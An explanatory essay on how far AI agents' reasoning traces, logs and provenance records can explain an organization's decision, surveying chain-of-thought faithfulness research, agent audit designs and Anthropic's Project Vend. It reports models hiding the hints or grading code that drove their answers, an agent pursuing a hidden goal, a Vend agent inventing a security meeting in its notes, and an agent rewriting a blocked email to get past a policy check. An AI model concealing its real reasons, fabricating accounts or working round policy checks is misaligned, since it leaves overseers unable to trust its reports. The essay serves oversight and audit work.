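*Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) examines the disagreements about the professor. In 883 cases only the second method found an acknowledgment, and in two cases only Claude did. Nearly all the disagreements were about whether a mention of the professor showed reliance. The choice of judge also changes the ranking of the 12 models, with Qwen3.5-27B first by the second method and seventh by Claude's judgements.

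*Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a post from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, gives an example of how hard it can be to judge whether a model's stated reasoning shows why it acted. DeepSeek-R1 had to advise on an 87-year-old patient who was mentally competent and refused insulin. The prompt contained grading code that accepted only option B, seeking a legal guardian. The model's reasoning repeatedly favoured option C, respecting the refusal. It also noted that the code expected B and proposed to go along with that, then returned to C, but the model's final answer was B.

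One judge, Claude Opus 4.8, concluded that the reasoning relied on the code. Claude 3 Opus concluded that the reasoning argued against using the code. In its explanation to the user, DeepSeek-R1 defended B on medical and legal grounds and didn't mention the code.

### Newer models and cues from tools

Anthropic had said in the documentation for some recent models that hint tests no longer worked, because the models had largely stopped using the hints. The Redwood Research post disputes this. All 30 models it covers, including Claude Fable 5 and the GPT-5.6 family, still followed some wrong hints. The GPT-5.6 models were among those that followed wrong hints most often, and their reasoning rarely mentioned the hints.

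All 30 models were also less likely to acknowledge a hint that pointed to the correct answer than one that pointed to a wrong answer. The median difference was 34 percentage points, or 19 after the researchers removed questions that a model sometimes got right without help. An agent's stated reasoning may therefore be less reliable for explaining its sound decisions than its mistakes.

Agents in a pipeline get much of their information from tools. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues...*, tested whether getting information from a tool rather than from the user affects whether models acknowledge its influence. They gave 15 open-weight models cues about a user's preferences, such as political views, and then a request on a related topic, such as a county vote on resettling refugees. They put the same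 cue either in the user's message or in a tool result. When an answer followed the preference, the researchers checked whether the reasoning stated a decision to tailor it.

Every model stated this less often when the cue came from a tool. The difference ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Models also stated it less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material, such as emails, than when a summary gave it explicitly. A second judge's rates were higher for every model but showed the same main patterns.

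Instructing models to attribute information to its source did not reliably help. It narrowed the gap between tools and user messages in seven models and widened it in four. In four of those seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the models more often followed preferences in the user's message without saying so.

The experiment used a single tool call that the researchers had written in advance, so it doesn't show what happens over a long run. But it suggests that if the wholesaler's planning agent came across a manager's irritated emails about the supplier while looking something up, the emails might sway its recommendation without appearing in its reasoning.

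### Whether the action follows the text

Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, tested whether a model's stated reasoning influences its actions by swapping the reasoning. Their agent had to archive unlocked files without touching locked ones. They made pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked, and had the model write its reasoning for each. They then gave the model the history with the locked file and the reasoning written for the unlocked one. Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 43 of 114 pairs, but never did so with the reasoning it had written for the locked file.

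This is good evidence that the text guided the action. But when the researchers edited only the statements about the lock, the action changed in just one pair. The agent seems to have followed the text's conclusions and plan more than the fact that was meant to justify them. If the same were true of the planning agent, "I recommend cancelling" could be influential even if "both risk checks flagged this supplier" was not. Both models in the study were small. Swapping the reasoning also had little effect on the other model, Qwen3.5-9B, in a harder version where a file's lock changed during the run.

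Some parts of a model's stated reasoning affect its answer more than others. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut off three models' reasoning after each sentence and asked for an answer. The answer usually became fixed in a single step, on average nearer the middle of the reasoning than the end. Gemma 4 often reached that point after 13% to 23% of its reasoning. The models often expressed doubt or rechecked their work in later sentences, but those sentences had almost no effect on the answer. If the planning agent had added "I should consider whether these figures are current", the owner couldn't assume that the recommendation was still undecided when the agent wrote it.

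The reasoning a model writes before its answer can help produce that answer. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, found that on multi-step arithmetic, models computed the answer piece by piece as they wrote, rather than working it out when they received the problem.

An agent can also carry out its stated decision even when that decision doesn't follow from its stated reasoning. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026), models played poker and labeled their decisions. Their actions contradicted the label only 0.7% to 1.8% of the time. In a separate test, Claude Haiku 4.5 also had to state its chance of winning, the chance it needed to justify staying in, and the rule it was applying. In one hand it gave these chances as 42% and 16.7%. By its own rule it should have raised, but it instead matched the previous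 bet because the hand seemed "marginal".

Of the 653 errors Wang could analyse, 218 were of this kind, and 99.5% of those were on the cautious side. Telling the model to apply the rule mechanically roughly halved the rate. Anyone can run the same check on the planning agent's text without access to the model. The text passes, since two flags are more than the one required, but this shows only that the reasoning is coherent.

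### What an omission shows

*CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) argues against treating a model's stated reasoning as an explanation, and estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using such reasoning treated it as one. Zaman and Srivastava reply that tests of whether a model mentions a hint it used wrongly count an incomplete account as a false one. A short text can't include everything a model computed, so it may omit the hint and still describe the rest correctly.

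In one of their experiments, models answered the same question many times. With the professor hint and 16 attempts, Gemma 3 had about a 90% chance of mentioning the professor at least once, while two other small models stayed below 50%. Extra attempts hardly helped with two less conversational kinds of hint. Some omissions are therefore due to chance, but that doesn't help the owner, who has only the text from the run that cancelled the contract.

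Their other main experiment asks how a hint reaches the answer when the reasoning doesn't mention it. Let P(question, reasoning) be the probability that the model chooses the hinted answer, given a version of the question and a piece of reasoning. The researchers compare two effects:

direct effect = P(with hint, reasoning written without it) − P(without hint, reasoning written without it)

indirect effect = P(without hint, reasoning written with it) − P(without hint, reasoning written without it)

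The professor hint had an indirect effect clearly different from zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions. This means the hint influenced the models' answers partly through their stated reasoning, even though that reasoning didn't mention the professor.

This is a strong argument against the view that the text has no effect, but a weaker argument that the text states the model's reasons, because a reader would see a case for the hinted answer and no sign that the hint had influenced it. The same can happen in decisions about people. *Unfaithful chain-of-thought as nudged reasoning* gives the example of models whose judgement of a résumé depends on the applicant's gender and ethnicity, although their reasoning doesn't say so.

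There is more reason to trust an agent's written reasoning when the task is too hard to do without it. *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, describes tests in which models could use clues to answer questions that were otherwise infeasible. When a model needed written reasoning to use a clue, the text almost always contained enough information for an automated monitor to detect this. METR concluded that monitoring is more reliable for complex reasoning.

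This argument applies only weakly to the planning agent's decision, because a capable model can apply a one-flag rule without writing anything down. It applies better to working out the late-delivery rate from hundreds of rows. Stronger models may also need to write less. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026) reports that Astra, one of the frontier models it covers, works out elementary steps internally and writes down only the higher-level ones. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 could pursue a simple hidden goal alongside its main task when given meaningless filler text, which provided room for extra computation.

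### When the reader gets only a summary or the answer

Many readers never see the full reasoning. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) took 10,506 cases where a model had followed a hint and searched the reasoning and the final answers separately for words related to the hint.

| Where the words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
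| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

A word search is crude because it counts passing mentions and misses paraphrases. But the difference between reasoning and answers is large enough to show that a manager who reads only an agent's answer can miss influences mentioned in its reasoning. GPT-OSS-120B is the extreme case, with the words appearing in its reasoning 93% of the time and in none of its 819 answers.

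If a provider returns only a summary of the planning agent's reasoning, and the summary doesn't mention the instruction to reduce the number of suppliers, the owner can't tell whether the full reasoning mentioned it. In the Redwood Research tests, the newest Claude models and all the GPT and Gemini models provided only summaries, so their scores aren't directly comparable with those of models that show the full text. If the provider returns no reasoning, the owner has to rely on the agent's inputs, output and replays.

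### Reasoning text in a provenance graph

The reasoning text is still worth keeping because it helps investigators choose what to test first. In a provenance graph, it should be a separate entity, marked as full text or a summary. The software can record an instrumented link from the text to the model call that generated it. The software should also record which later calls had the text in their context, because some agent software removes earlier reasoning by default, as Mouseli and Moayedi note of the Qwen models they used.

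The agent's stated reasons need a different label. The planning agent cites the flags as grounds for cancelling, so the graph can include a declared Support link from the flags to the recommendation, attributed to the planning agent. A reviewer can check this link against the instructions and the flags. It should not become a Depend-on link without a replay or similar evidence.

An input's link shouldn't be removed just because the agent's stated reasoning doesn't mention that input. The instruction to reduce the number of suppliers was in the planning agent's context, so its Use link stays in the graph. Replays might still reveal an influence that the agent's reasoning never mentioned.

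## From the agents' trace to the organization's reasons

The owner asked why the wholesaler cancelled the contract, and the wholesaler is a company, not one of the agents in its pipeline. With a complete trace in hand, the owner might argue like this:

1. The trace contains every step that mattered to the decision.
2. It shows each agent's reason for what it did.
3. The agents' reasons add up to the firm's reason.
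4. Therefore the trace shows why the firm cancelled.

An agent's stated reasoning can leave out some of what influenced the agent, so a trace alone doesn't establish the agents' reasons. Even if models always wrote down their reasons in full, people would still have settled much of the decision before the run began, and the agents' reasons, taken together, might not be the firm's reasons.

### Choices made before the run

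Before the monitoring agent opened the spreadsheet, people had set the 5% limit, written the one-flag rule, told the planning agent to reduce the number of suppliers, chosen the models and decided that the manager would see one paragraph. The trace can include the results of these choices, such as the text of the instructions, but it doesn't show anyone making them. If the owner asks why one flag was enough, the answer depends on why a developer chose that rule months earlier, perhaps because a two-flag rule had let bad suppliers through.

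Options that nobody considered also leave no event in the trace. The wholesaler could have warned the supplier, asked for a discount or called to find out what was wrong. No agent considered any of these, and a reader who follows the steps from the memo to the cancellation may never notice, because each step follows naturally from the one before.

A missing event can also be ambiguous. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of a log's coverage of a run can't by itself distinguish a phase that never happened from one that happened but wasn't recorded. They suggest that software may need to mark the start and end of each phase. These markers could show that the pipeline skipped its check of the figures, but only if someone had defined that check as a phase.

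HANSARD, the design by Sardianos and colleagues for investigating harm done by groups of agents, includes a similar alarm. It goes off when an agent saves to memory something that depends on an untrusted source and cites no recorded check. It would have flagged the 9% memo if someone had marked the spreadsheet as untrusted. Both alarms require people to decide in advance which omissions matter.

The log's claim to be "complete" can also be checked only for the channels it records. In HANSARD, recorders outside the agents' control cover model calls, tool calls, messages between agents, memory writes and delegations. They number the entries on each channel, so if entries 41 and 43 are in the log but 42 isn't, something is missing. A digital signature alone would not reveal the gap. The numbering can't reveal anything that happened outside these channels, such as a conversation about the supplier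 between the manager and the sales director over lunch.

### Instructions, delegation and approvals

Better records can cover many of the choices made before a run. An audit trail like the one Ojewale and colleagues propose would show who approved each version of the instructions and why, and each trace could record which version was in force. A saved list of tools can also show which options an agent never had. If the execution agent's only tool for dealing with suppliers was `cancel_contract`, the list would show the owner that the agent couldn't have sent a warning.

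The wholesaler has to save all this at the time. As Nian and colleagues point out, an auditor who arrives afterwards can gather surviving evidence from several systems, but can't recreate evidence that nobody captured. HANSARD therefore has the company seal and publish a profile before the company's agents do anything. The profile lists the channels that the company records, those it knows it doesn't, and the thresholds for alarms. An investigator can then tell whether a missing record has disappeared or the company never planned to keep it.

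A delegation chain shows who gave whom the authority to act. Without it, an auditor may see only the last link. In one of Nian and colleagues' examples, one agent hands a task to a second, which uses another company's software to fetch sensitive data. The log records the second agent's request but does not show that the first agent started the task. A full chain would lead from the execution agent back to whoever allowed the pipeline to end contracts. That person may have had no view about this supplier, so the chain would show where the agent's authority came from but not the reason for using it.

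An approval is closer to the decision, but at best it shows that someone using the manager's account accepted a specific proposal at a specific time, after the software had displayed a specific text. If the delegation records show that the manager had the power to end contracts, the approval also shows that the firm authorized the cancellation. It doesn't show that the manager read the text, believed it, or approved for the reason it gave.

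Earlier refusals can change the meaning of an approval. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that tries to send an email, is stopped by a policy check, rewrites the email and gets a person's approval on the second attempt. If the log contains only the approved email, an auditor can't tell whether the agent fixed a problem or found a way around the policy. The wholesaler should record any cancellation request that the manager turned down and what changed before the next request.

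### Three agents and two questions

Even with all these records, the owner would need a way to derive the firm's reasons from the agents' reasons. Suppose the wholesaler replaces its planning agent with three agents that vote. They judge whether the supplier's deliveries are late and whether there is a cheaper alternative. The firm's policy is to cancel only if both are true.

| | Deliveries are late | There is a cheaper alternative | Cancel |
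|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent B | Yes | No | No |
| Agent C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each agent applies the policy correctly, but the majority's answers contradict the policy. If the firm counts votes on whether to cancel, it keeps the supplier by two votes to one. If it counts votes on each condition and then applies the policy, it cancels, although only agent A favoured cancelling.

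The pattern comes from legal research on courts with several judges. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation*, three judges must decide whether a contract forbade an action and whether the defendant did it. The defendant is liable only if both are true, and the judges split exactly as the three agents do. Kornhauser and Sager (2004) write that a group in this position can be rational about its reasons by voting on the reasons, or about outcomes by voting on the outcomes, but unlike an ideally consistent individual, it can't be rational about both.

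All three agents' traces would be the same whichever way the firm counted the votes. Agent A's trace comes closest to giving the firm's reason to cancel, because A accepted both conditions, but A could have left the same trace in a firm that kept the supplier. With a third condition, such as a low cancellation fee, there might not be even one trace like A's. If each agent accepts a different two of the three conditions, each condition passes by two votes to one, and a firm that counts votes on each condition cancels even though no agent is in favour.

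A replay would not trace the firm's reason to any one agent either. When the firm counts votes on each condition, changing any one of the four "yes" votes in the table would save the contract. The cancellation therefore depended on Agent B's vote on lateness, even though B's own conclusion was to keep the supplier.

The firm could instead answer the three questions in a fixed order, with each answer limiting the later ones. It would settle the first two by majority vote, and the policy would then determine the answer to the third.

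| Last question | Late? | Cheaper alternative? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to cancel | Yes | Yes | Cancel |
| Whether there is a cheaper alternative | Yes | No | Keep |
| Whether deliveries are late | No | Yes | Keep |

If the question about price comes last, the firm keeps the supplier because there is supposedly no cheaper alternative. If the question about lateness comes last, it keeps the supplier because the deliveries are supposedly on time. In both cases, two of the three agents reject the firm's reason. The agents' votes stay the same, so the order of the questions alone determines the decision and the reason for it.

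In *Group agency and supervenience*, List and Pettit conclude from cases like this that if a group is to be rational, its judgement on a question must generally depend on its members' judgements about several questions taken together, not just that one. Suppose agent A accepts both conditions and the other two agents reject both. Again one agent in three favours cancelling, but now neither condition has a majority, so a firm that votes on the conditions keeps the supplier. An auditor who knew only how many agents favoured cancelling couldn't work out what that firm would do.

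### Recording the rule

The wholesaler can record the voting rule. If the record contains the votes, the policy and the order of the questions, anyone can calculate the decision and the grounds for it under the rule. So although the voting example shows that no single agent's trace contains the firm's reason, a record of the whole procedure might.

The reply works best when ordinary code counts the votes. If another agent counts them, somebody still has to check that it followed the rule.

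Recording a rule also doesn't explain why the firm chose it, and no rule is an automatic choice. List and Pettit proved the first of several theorems to this effect in 2002. A later version, by Dietrich and List, concerns four modest requirements:

- The rule works for every combination of votes in which each voter is consistent.
- It always answers every question, and the answers are consistent.
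- Its answer to each question depends only on the votes on that question.
- If all the voters agree on an answer, the group gives that answer.

For linked questions like the wholesaler's, the only rules that meet all four requirements copy the judgements of one fixed voter. Voting on the conditions fails the third requirement, because the votes on lateness and price determine whether to cancel. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes rules that can leave some questions unanswered. Under such a rule, the firm could refer split votes to a person. The pipeline's designer has to choose a rule, and the record should include that choice alongside the instructions.

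Some firms may have no rule to record. *Collective Wisdom* says that a group can form judgements only if it has some structure for producing them, such as a voting procedure or a way of deliberating. A random crowd of pedestrians has none. If three agents commented on the supplier in a shared file and someone then happened to cancel the contract, an auditor who reported that the firm had voted on the conditions would be making up the firm's reason.

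The philosopher Peter French developed an account of such structures for companies in 1979. He held that every company has an internal decision structure with two parts. The first is an organization chart, which shows positions and their levels of authority. The second is a set of rules that determines what counts as a company decision, including who must ratify it and which company policies can support it. He thought that when a decision passes through this structure, the company acts for reasons of its own.

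In the original pipeline, the manager ratified the cancellation, and the policy behind it was to avoid suppliers that are late with more than 5% of orders. On French's account, the firm's reason would therefore be lateness. If the manager secretly held a grudge against the sales director, that would be the manager's reason but not the firm's. The instruction to reduce the number of suppliers could be one of the firm's reasons if the board adopted it as policy. If a developer added it without asking anyone, it was never the firm's policy, though it may have influenced the recommendation.

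Critics object that companies often don't make decisions the way their official structure sets out. Some also hold that only people can intend anything, so responsibility ultimately rests with individuals. Pettit, in *Groups with Minds of their Own*, defends a view closer to French's, on which some organized groups think in a way that is discontinuous with how their members think. The owner needn't settle whether firms have minds, because "the firm's reason" can mean the grounds on which its accepted procedure reached the decision.

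The objection about official structures matters more in practice. If replays showed that, without the developer's unauthorized line, the planning agent would have recommended keeping the supplier, giving lateness as the whole explanation would be misleading. The owner should then report both the official grounds and the unauthorized influence.

### Project Vend

Much can remain unexplained even when the investigators also designed the system. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how an agent based on Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. Anthropic's partner in the project was Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety. The agent chose the stock, set prices and answered customers. Its instructions were to make a profit, and it kept notes because the shop's full history would not fit in its context.

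On 31 March, the agent described a conversation about restocking with a nonexistent person called Sarah at Andon Labs. It later said it had signed a contract in person at the Simpsons' home address, and the next morning it offered to deliver products while wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees pointed out that it couldn't do this, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security staff. Its notes then described a meeting in which security told it that someone had modified it to believe it was a person, as an April Fool's joke. After giving employees this explanation, it went back to running the shop.

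No such meeting took place. An investigator who relied on the notes would have found a clear but false reason for the agent's behaviour. Before the episode, Anthropic had also told the agent that it was using email when it was using Slack, a workplace messaging service. This may have contributed to the confusion, but Anthropic writes that it doesn't understand exactly what triggered the episode or how the agent recovered. The account mentions no replays, which might have narrowed down the possible triggers.

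Anthropic's follow-up, also titled *Project Vend* (2025), covers a second phase with newer models, better tools and more agents. One new agent acted as chief executive and had to approve financial decisions. It denied more than 100 requests for lenient treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many. Anthropic notes that this agent shared many of the shop agent's blind spots, which makes sense because both used the same underlying model. An approval from such an agent is weak evidence of an independent check.

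Discounts fell by about 80% after the chief executive agent started, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The shop eventually began to make money, though Anthropic suggests this may have been despite the new agent. Several other things changed during the same period, including the models and instructions, so the sales records can't show which change was responsible. The records do show that the shop sold its own branded hats very cheaply, but Anthropic isn't entirely sure why.

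The vote on a name for the chief executive went wrong partly because the shop agent lost track of what the vote was for. An employee persuaded it, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for one name. The agent then announced that the colleague who had suggested the name was now the chief executive, and the people running the project had to step in. Even an accurate count would not have justified that result, because nobody had held an election for the job.

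Anthropic suspects that many of the agents' mistakes came from their training to be helpful, which made them behave more like a friend than a business. If so, an important cause predates the shop, and no log of the shop's activity could record it. The models are old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones may run a shop much better, but their training will still predate the log.

Andon Labs has since opened a shop in San Francisco managed by an agent called Luna. In August 2026 the company reported that Luna had recommended dismissing an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts (Stan, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, 2026). Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it. It recommended the dismissal only after staff at Andon Labs asked it to find its own rules and consider whether the employee was still a good fit. People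 at the company then reviewed and carried out the recommendation.

If a trace covered only the final steps, it would look as though Luna had noticed the lateness and applied its policy. The lateness may well explain why the company dismissed this employee, but the request from staff explains why it did so in August instead of months earlier. The company's reason also depends on what the reviewers accepted, because Andon Labs, not Luna, is the employer.

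### Matching claims to evidence

An investigator can avoid overstating what a trace shows by deciding beforehand how much evidence each kind of claim needs. Sardianos and colleagues propose four tiers of evidence, from E0 to E3. They demand a lot of evidence because they assume that the agents may have tried to mislead the investigator and that someone may have tampered with part of the logging system. The table's last row is an addition to their scheme that covers claims about reasons.

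| Claim | Evidence needed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| This is worth investigating. | E0: an account that fits the events in the trace | The memo may have led to the cancellation. |
| This is what the log recorded. | E1: a sealed trace from one recorder, with proof that nobody altered or removed entries | The planning agent received two flags. |
| This caused the outcome. | E2: everything in E1, plus replays with a stated margin of error and limits of the search | Without the flags, the agent would not have recommended cancelling. |
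| This person or organization was answerable. | E3: everything in E2, confirmed by independent recorders in separate organizations | The warehouse company was answerable for the stale figures. |
| This was the firm's reason. | The consideration, the rule that turned it into a decision, proof that someone with authority had adopted the rule, and replays in which changing the consideration changes the decision as the rule requires | The firm cancelled because it took the supplier to be late with more than 5% of orders. |

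A claim about reasons needs its own row because the E2 evidence for a cause isn't enough to establish a reason. A memo can cause a cancellation by being too long for the context, and an instruction can cause one without being the firm's policy. E3 isn't enough either, because the supplier's system might independently confirm that the cancellation arrived, but not the grounds for it. An agent's stated reasons add little in this scheme because HANSARD keeps them as documents with no causal links to anything the agent did.

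The scheme also requires investigators to state the limits of a search, because a search that finds nothing doesn't prove that the agent played no part. To find a cause hidden by backups, an investigator may need to hold several idle agents fixed during a replay, and can try only so many combinations. If the search finds nothing, the investigator may report only that there was no cause within those limits.

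The tier a finding can reach also depends on what the company prepared beforehand. Without sealed recording, every finding stays at E0, however carefully someone investigates afterwards, so the wholesaler's ordinary trace would support nothing higher. A company that sets up the recorders and saves what is needed for replays can reach E1 and E2. It can reach E3 only with standing arrangements for other organizations to publish proofs of their own logs.

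That is too strict for an owner looking into an honest mistake, who can reasonably accept an unsealed log that nobody had a motive to change. It is more sensible when the wholesaler wants compensation from the warehouse company, which has good reason to question the log. Sardianos and colleagues propose the scheme as a design, and nobody has tested whether it would prevent wrong conclusions in real investigations.

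The scheme also can't account for the manager's decision, because nobody can replay it. The E2 evidence therefore stops at the planning agent's recommendation, before the approval that led to the cancellation. For that step, the investigator has to rely on the saved paragraph, the approval and whatever the manager is willing to say.
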